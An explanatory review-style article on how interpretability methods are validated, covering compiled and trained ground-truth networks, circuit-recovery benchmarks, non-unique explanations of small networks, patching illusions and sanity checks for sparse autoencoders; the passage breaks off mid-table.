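Tracr works out which values each variable can take, builds a component for each operation and arranges the components in layers, so that every result is computed before a later component uses it. The MLP here only has to recognise one token. The attention head gives a score of 1 to each position it should read and 0 to the rest, then multiplies the scores by 100. The softmax function turns these scores into weights proportional to their exponentials. Because e¹⁰⁰ is far larger than e⁰, the third position gives almost exactly one third of its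 attention to each of the first three tokens. The average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, as the program requires. The compiled model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer have to alternate.

Activation patching recovers this circuit. Take x, a, c, x as the base and c, a, x, a as the source, for which the right answer is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4:

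| Component patched | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| First attention layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| First MLP | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 |
| Second attention layer | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 |
| Second MLP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

However, the two components in the circuit give the same result, so this test does not show that one detects "x" and the other takes an average.

Unlike trained weights, most compiled weights are zero, and Tracr gives every variable its own places in each token's list from the first layer to the last. In the example, the list has 14 numbers, one for is_x, one for frac_prevs and the rest for the input. Trained networks probably pack many features into shared dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A method could therefore do well on a compiled model only because its weights are mostly zero and its variables are kept separate.

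Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a compression step that shortens the lists. The "x" program worked about as well with six numbers as with 14. A compressed program for sorting numbers also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each position. After compression, the compiler's labels were therefore no longer an exact ground truth.

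### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues looked for a way to get natural-looking weights without losing track of the circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It assigns each variable V in the program to one or more components A of a new network. During training, it patches both with values from the same source input and adjusts the network until the outputs match:

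L_interchange = Σ Loss(program(b; V ← s), network(b; A ← s))

Here b is the base, s is the source, and the arrow means "takes its value from". A second term rewards correct answers when nothing is patched.

This leaves a gap, because training never patches the components outside the circuit. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and component A should hold 3x. The network adds up three components:

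A = 3x, B = x, C = 2 − x

Its answers are always right. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching A gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, as the program does. But patching B gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 when the answer should still be 5. So B affects the output even though it is outside the circuit.

The strict version that Gupta and colleagues developed adds a penalty for this:

L_strict = Σ Loss(correct output for b, network(b; C ← s))

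where C now stands for any component outside the circuit. Such a component can still add a constant amount to the output, since patching would not change it.

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. Nearly all follow RASP programs for small tasks, such as flagging spam keywords or removing repeated tokens. Gupta and colleagues also included a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. They trained the main 16 networks until both kinds of patching gave the right output every time on validation data. In tests, patching a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time. Without the strict penalty, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

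Other interventions gave less clear results. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting a single component outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75% of the time in the median case. Gupta and colleagues also replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations, a common test of a proposed circuit. Accuracy then ranged from 0% to 100%. The network that scored 0% calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, and an error of 0.05 counted as wrong. With a tolerance of 0.25, its accuracy would be 84%.

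A researcher who found one of these circuits in an ordinary model might therefore reject it, even though the network was trained to have it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true. They also note that replacing many activations at once can push a network outside its normal range, much as deleting pixels does. This could make the ground truth less reliable, since it is established through such interventions.

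InterpBench checked how realistic its networks were by comparing them with compiled networks and with ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. For the "x" program, it measured how far each network's distribution of weights differed from that of an ordinary network, where 0 means no difference. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench network 0.16. It also ran a circuit-finding method called ACDC, removed the components ACDC rejected, and recorded the accuracy at various settings. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.

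### Which methods recover the circuits

ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and removing it if the output barely changes. Gupta and colleagues compared it with four other methods on the main 16 networks. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The third column shows how often ACDC would have the higher AUROC if each method were applied to a randomly chosen network:

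| Method | How it works | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates the effect of patching every connection from gradients | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | Learns which components it can switch off | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages the gradients along a path | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Learns which connections it can switch off | 0.541 | 0.028 |

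ACDC clearly beat the first two methods, but its lead over EAP with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown either ACDC or subnetwork probing to be clearly better.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. Using circuits of ten fixed sizes, they found that EAP with integrated gradients had the highest median AUROC, ahead of two new methods that the researchers introduced, which scored 0.950 and 0.946. ACDC came first when they used every available threshold instead.

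A high AUROC can also hide a poor result at the top of the ranking. Suppose a circuit has 50 of a network's 1,000 connections, and a method ranks 50 wrong connections first, then the 50 right ones, then the other 900. Each right connection ranks above 900 of the 950 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.947, yet the top 50 contain none of the circuit. Real results were less extreme but showed a similar problem. When Tan and colleagues limited the method with a median AUROC of 0.946 to as many connections as the true circuit has, it found a median of 46% of the circuit's connections. ACDC and plain EAP found more, despite slightly lower AUROCs.

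Tan and colleagues also scored the circuits by how well they preserved the network's behaviour, which does not require a known answer. Both versions of subnetwork probing beat the method that scored 0.946 on this measure, although neither was better at recovering the planted connections. Different sets of connections can produce the same behaviour, so a researcher who had only the behavioural scores might have preferred the wrong circuit.

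InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its networks because those networks had the same circuits as eight others. They also tried to add 30 programs, but 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. A benchmark built this way over-represents programs that this kind of training can reproduce.

### Agents that explain a known circuit

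In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built AgenticInterpBench to test whether language-model agents can explain what a circuit's parts do once the circuit has been found. The benchmark has 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. An agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", describe what the component does and say what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues took the correct answers from the RASP programs rather than from published circuits, which an agent may remember from its training.

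Their agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it, often by patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
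| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores look less impressive given that an agent that always chose "mapper" would be right 44% of the time, since it is the right label for 72 of the 163 components. Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 17 components.

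Removing the hypothesis-testing stage lowered the share of correct labels by at most seven percentage points, and for Qwen the share rose by one. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the network for only 15 tasks, and for four tasks it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

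Khan and colleagues list several limits. The agent does not have to find the circuit. The circuits are small and algorithmic, with about two components on average, and the results come from a single agent design.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary networks?

*Zach Furman's Shortform*, a series of posts on the LessWrong forum, uses the microprocessor study to warn interpretability researchers that they can easily fool themselves. One of InterpBench's creators asked why researchers should not simply require tests on networks with a known ground truth. In this view, they would only have to make the test network realistic enough, instead of addressing every possible source of doubt.

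Furman agreed that such tests are valuable but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in the usual way cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular one, they have to ask whether the algorithm and the training are realistic. Furman did not think the problem was unsolvable, but concluded that a good score on InterpBench cannot replace ordinary scientific caution.

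The existing realism checks do not resolve the dilemma. One compares weight distributions, but shuffling the weights within a trained layer would leave their distribution the same while destroying what the layer computes, so a similar distribution is weak evidence of a similar algorithm. The other check relies on ACDC, one of the methods that the benchmark is meant to test. To judge directly whether a planted circuit resembles the ones that ordinary training produces, researchers would need to know what those look like, which is what they hope to learn by using the methods.

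Gupta and colleagues defend a more modest use of the benchmark, arguing that a method which can't find the circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results on large ones. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". But a method that fails on these networks may still work on real models. Lindner and colleagues concede that a method might depend on features that only real models have. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores, and suggest that this is one reason plain EAP did badly. If so, its low score partly reflects how they built the benchmark.

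For a small direct comparison, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a ten-component circuit that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, where it adds three numbers. Human raters judged eight of the descriptions correct when HyVE used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six when it used GPT-5.4, but only one when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, and Khan and colleagues had to infer the reference answers from their own interventions because nobody had written the program that Llama runs.

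## Counting the explanations that fit a tiny network

Nobody has written down the program that an ordinary network runs, but if the network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with a few hidden neurons, trained on logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They wanted to check the assumption that only one explanation will fit, which researchers rarely state but often imply when they write about "the circuit" behind a behaviour.

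### Two search strategies

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The circuit passes if it gives the same answers as the full network after the researcher removes everything outside it. To interpret it, the researcher assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND, and a threshold that separates activations counting as 1 from those counting as 0. The 0 or 1 that a neuron's gate computes from the values of the neurons that feed it must match the 0 or 1 read from the neuron's activation when the network runs.

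The other strategy is to choose an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and then search for neurons that hold its intermediate results. The test works like interchange intervention training but leaves the weights alone. The researcher patches a variable and its matching neurons from the same source input and checks whether the two final answers agree:

interchange accuracy = base–source pairs with matching answers / all pairs

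Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 pairs for each variable. A score of 1 means the network responded to every swap as the algorithm predicted.

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each:

| Strategy | What passed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Circuit first | Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 |
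| Algorithm first | Algorithms, out of two tried | 2 |
| Algorithm first | Ways to place those algorithms in the network | 159 |

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks where nothing passed. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced these numbers, but not to one.

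These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because some of the explanations are equivalent. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56, that passed the interchange test. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so they are logically the same algorithm. The other two add a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. A strict reader might count one algorithm, or two at most. But two neurons in this network carry "A or B", so even that one algorithm has more than one possible location.

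### Two perfect explanations of one network

A small network built by hand shows that explanations can differ in more than wording. Its first layer has three neurons:

p = ReLU(A − B)

q = ReLU(B − A)

r = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The network's second layer has two neurons, u = ReLU(p + q + r) and v = ReLU(r). The output is u − v, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5.

| A, B | p, q, r | u, v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
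| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Alice proposes that neuron p detects A without B, neuron q detects B without A, and the network outputs 1 if either does. To test this, she takes (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source and patches p, changing it from 0 to 1. Then u is 2, v is 1 and the output is 1, as her algorithm predicts. The output will match her prediction for every pair, because u − v = (p + q + r) − r = p + q.

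Bob proposes that neuron u computes whether at least one input is 1, neuron v computes whether both are, and the network outputs 1 if only the first condition is true. He takes (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source and patches v from 1 to 0. The output is 1 − 0 = 1, as his algorithm predicts. He will also get the right result for every other pair, because u and v are always 0 or 1, and u − v is 1 only when u is 1 and v is 0.

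Both algorithms score a perfect 1. They share no intermediate variables, and only Bob's computes "A and B". A complete description of the network would include both sets of steps, but someone who had tested only Alice's algorithm would have no reason to look for Bob's.

### Identifiability

Statisticians have a name for the property that is missing here. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value θ of some unknown parameters. It is identifiable if

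θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

so that different parameter values never predict exactly the same data. If the data depend only on the sum a + b, for example, no amount of data can distinguish a = 1, b = 3 from a = 2, b = 2.

To conclude that an explanation with a perfect score on a test of faithfulness is the only one, a researcher would also have to show that every other explanation scores lower, and testing the first explanation provides no information about that. In their later paper on the dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability is only an analogy for now, because nobody has fully recast interpretability as a problem of statistical inference.

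The paper traces the lack of identifiability to two causes. The first is underspecification, which means that the available data are not enough to choose between explanations. In one circuit from the XOR experiments, two neurons, c and d, feed the output neuron, which could be interpreted as computing either "not c" or "d and not c". These differ only when c and d are both 0, which none of the four inputs produces. A researcher could decide between them by setting c and d to 0 and reading the output.

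Underspecification is worse for anyone who sees only a network's answers. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had all learned to track, without error, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. By an interchange test with a threshold of 0.9, the smallest group of neurons that carried this information had two neurons in 10 networks, three neurons in 19 networks and four neurons in one network.

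Overdetermination means that a network contains several mechanisms, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. For example, a network could compute XOR twice, in separate sets of neurons, add the two results and answer 1 if the total is above 0.5. Either set would be enough alone. More data would not rule out either mechanism, because the network contains both. Interventions can mislead here, as they did with the beak and the wing, because switching off either set alone does not change the answer. McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behaviour in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

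### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

In the XOR networks, each variable had its own neuron. Larger networks may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations h with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They patch part of the result and transform it back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen part taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search (DAS), another method from Geiger and colleagues, trains φ to maximize interchange accuracy. It normally allows only rotations of the activation space, on the assumption that networks encode information linearly, as directions in that space. But the underlying theory, causal abstraction, does not require φ to be linear.

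Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
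3. In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Each input produces distinct activations, so φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and records the value the algorithm's variable should have. After the patch, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The alignment is perfect whatever the network itself does, because φ has carried out the algorithm.

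The theorem's fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, but Sutter and colleagues included them in their experiments. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the name-completion task that the well-known GPT-2 circuit performs. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a non-linear φ, the interchange accuracy was 100% for models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task but could still be aligned with the algorithm, though less well after training than before.

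The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear φ gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training, even before the first step. Linear maps, including a rotation, gave more sensible scores, which rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model encodes the information linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference.

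The theorem shows that a perfect φ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to φ having too little capacity. In the sentence task, a φ trained on some names scored poorly on new ones. Held-out names and the comparison with random networks can therefore both reveal a lookup table of this kind.

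Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. The test may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly if φ is too simple, and there is growing evidence that some variables are encoded this way. If φ is too flexible, every explanation passes. They know of no principled way to choose how flexible φ should be. Without independent support for the assumption about encoding, the interchange test is another case of circular evaluation.

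### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Even a single direction in activation space can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ passes information from the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is not connected to the output. Unit h₂ is connected to the output but is 0 for every input.

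With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives the same output. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, so the hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant but connected to the output. A researcher could conclude that this direction stores the input, although the unpatched network uses neither unit.

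Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in the MLPs of language models. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space can't affect anything later. They used DAS to look for a direction that tells the model which of two names came first, again in the name-completion task. They searched an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and also the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers for each token. They then patched in activations from the same sentence with the names swapped:

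| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, the direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, the direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

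A fall of more than 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP did not produce the effect at all. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues even found a direction in it with a stronger effect.

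Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons, and argue that h₃, the unit that really carries the signal, would also fail the check for a disconnected part. The part of h₃'s direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

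That calculation leaves the vector shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling changes the hidden activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction also passes, because only one line in this network affects the output and the check reduces both directions to that line. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also concede that calling one direction faithful and another illusory is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap their roles.

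The reply is stronger on the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and note that their own searches routinely score much higher, at around 85% in one study of a larger model. They reproduced the pattern, with about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds would reduce this to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect that doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that a shift too small to change the answer still matters, because several components usually share a job and three with this much effect would together flip it.

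Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Each direction in that experiment came from a single pair of facts, so it may have captured nothing more general than "return the other answer".

*Parasite Features* (2026) supports the original warning and reports that even linear maps and rotations can fit spurious features. For instance, a subject's gender should not determine whether an English verb is singular or plural. But if a neuron with no influence on the output responds to gender, an alignment map can combine it with the direction for number, and patching "gender" will then change the verb.

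The two sides are partly answering different questions. Patching along the misleading direction controls the output, so it is useful to someone who wants to steer the model. But it does not show what the model does without patching, because no input can produce the activations (3, 2, 1).

### How the choice of method affects a circuit

Language models are too large for anyone to list all their circuits, but there is evidence that they have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one task. There are so many possible circuits that different sets of contributions are bound to add up to nearly the same total, just as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 both make 7. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and finds them functionally interchangeable.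 *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the analysis in defensible ways and finds that its circuits are not interchangeable. That would be more serious, because the explanation of the model would then depend on which circuit was chosen.

The number of alternative explanations may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from another input.

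Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even a tie-breaking rule can determine the result. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the programming language Lean. One model was ordinary, and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. To test whether the two used the same circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten highest-ranked attention heads in each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.666, which is about the value for two lists that share eight heads.

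Many heads had tied scores, however, and the program picked among them in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. For groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores.

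Sheng and Fu's other findings held up better. They ranked three training conditions by the size of their circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They also removed the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the simple proofs they were built from. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed above 99%. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which type of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it, how they broke ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

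### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses to their XOR results. One is to tighten the criteria until only one explanation passes. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. A stricter rule would require evidence that everything outside the explanation has no effect. Even then, Alice could leave out neuron r, because its contributions to u and v cancel and patching it never changes the output.

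*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Asking for a single explanation therefore only makes sense once the level of detail is fixed.

Another response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But two explanations of a neural network that agree on every test so far may disagree on new inputs. For example, the alignment maps that failed on unfamiliar names had been perfect on familiar ones.

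The last response is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, an approach that Vilas and colleagues borrowed from cognitive neuroscience in 2024. This would have caught most of the errors described here. Testing on untrained models exposes an overly flexible alignment map, removing the disconnected part of a direction exposes the effect in GPT-2's MLP, and breaking ties at random exposes the false overlap between circuits. The tests have to rely on different assumptions, or they will all miss the same errors. Even then, Alice's and Bob's explanations would probably both pass, since the network performs the steps each describes.

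## Sparse autoencoders compared with random ones

Alice and Bob could each give single neurons a meaning. This often fails in a language model because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of learned directions, and hope that each direction stands for one thing. Some of these researchers have compared the learned directions with random ones to find out how much the learning contributes.

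### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Each feature has a direction f in the space of activations, and an activation vector x is a weighted sum of these directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

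On any one input, most of the weights a are zero. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Two numbers can store four features if, for example, north is (0, 1), south is (0, −1), east is (1, 0) and west is (−1, 0). This works as long as opposites rarely occur together, since north and south would cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this kind of problem "interference". Reading one feature also picks up any other active features whose directions overlap with it, which matters less if features are rarely active.

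An SAE tries to recover the directions and weights from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which computes z, and a decoder, which computes a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are known as latents, and there are usually many times more of them than there are numbers in x. The encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly. Each latent also has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

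L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, weighted by λ. Newer designs limit the active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own.

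### Four substitutes for a list of true features

It would be easy to check an SAE against a list of the language model's true features, but nobody has one, and the usual way to look for them is to train an SAE. A list of human concepts would not be enough, because the network may divide things up differently. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the example of "is the letter L", which a network might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. Researchers rely on four proxies instead:

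- Reconstruction is usually measured by explained variance, which is 1 if x̂ always equals x and 0 if it does no better than the average activation.
- The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from another model's description of it.
- Sparse probing looks for the latent that best separates texts with a certain property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only this latent, or a few of the best ones.
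- Causal editing replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. The SAEs were set to match the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one learned direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

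In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. Three of the four architectures explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered three out of 3,200 while still explaining 67% of the variance.

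Part of the reason is that rare features hardly affect the reconstruction error. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the variance without learning the other features.

This cannot explain the failures with equal frequencies, but the compass example can show how they are possible. Suppose an SAE learns the four diagonal directions, north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, instead of the true ones. Half the inputs contain a single feature and half contain two neighbouring features, all with a strength of 1:

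| Input | Latents with the true directions | Latents with the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| East, (1, 0) | East 1 | North-east 0.71, south-east 0.71 |
| North and east, (1, 1) | North 1, east 1 | North-east 1.41 |
| Average sum of latents | 1.5 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly and have 1.5 active latents on average. But the activations have a smaller sum when the latents are the diagonals, so the standard loss is lower for the wrong directions. Each true direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest diagonal, so by the 0.8 rule the SAE with the diagonals has recovered none of them. Korznikov and colleagues note that such failures are to be expected, since earlier mathematical work had shown that sparse dictionaries are not identifiable under weak conditions.

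TopK succeeded when the features were equally frequent, so the data did contain enough information to find them. The data may still have been unusually difficult, because it had only five dimensions for each active feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with about 23 dimensions for each active feature. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

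Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that good reconstruction did not ensure good recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. The best SAEs scored about 0.88 out of 1 at detecting when a feature is active, while classifiers trained with the right answers scored 0.974. Since the features in this test really are directions, the researchers attribute the shortfall to the SAEs and not to the superposition hypothesis. However, the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so the SAEs had to leave out or merge most of the features. The researchers chose this size because they believe SAEs for language models are also too small.

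Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark. TopK again recovered features best, but Matryoshka did worst. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general. Recovering a feature should also require more than finding a similar direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's direction can closely match a feature even if the encoder almost never activates that latent.

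### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that are partly random:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
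- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely fix what each latent responds to. The decoder and the thresholds for activating latents still learn.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. If the usual scores reflect learned features, fully trained autoencoders should score much higher than the partly random versions. According to the paper's summary, the random baselines match the fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

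No single baseline achieved all three results. These are the detailed scores for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma's layer 12, with 160 active latents:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
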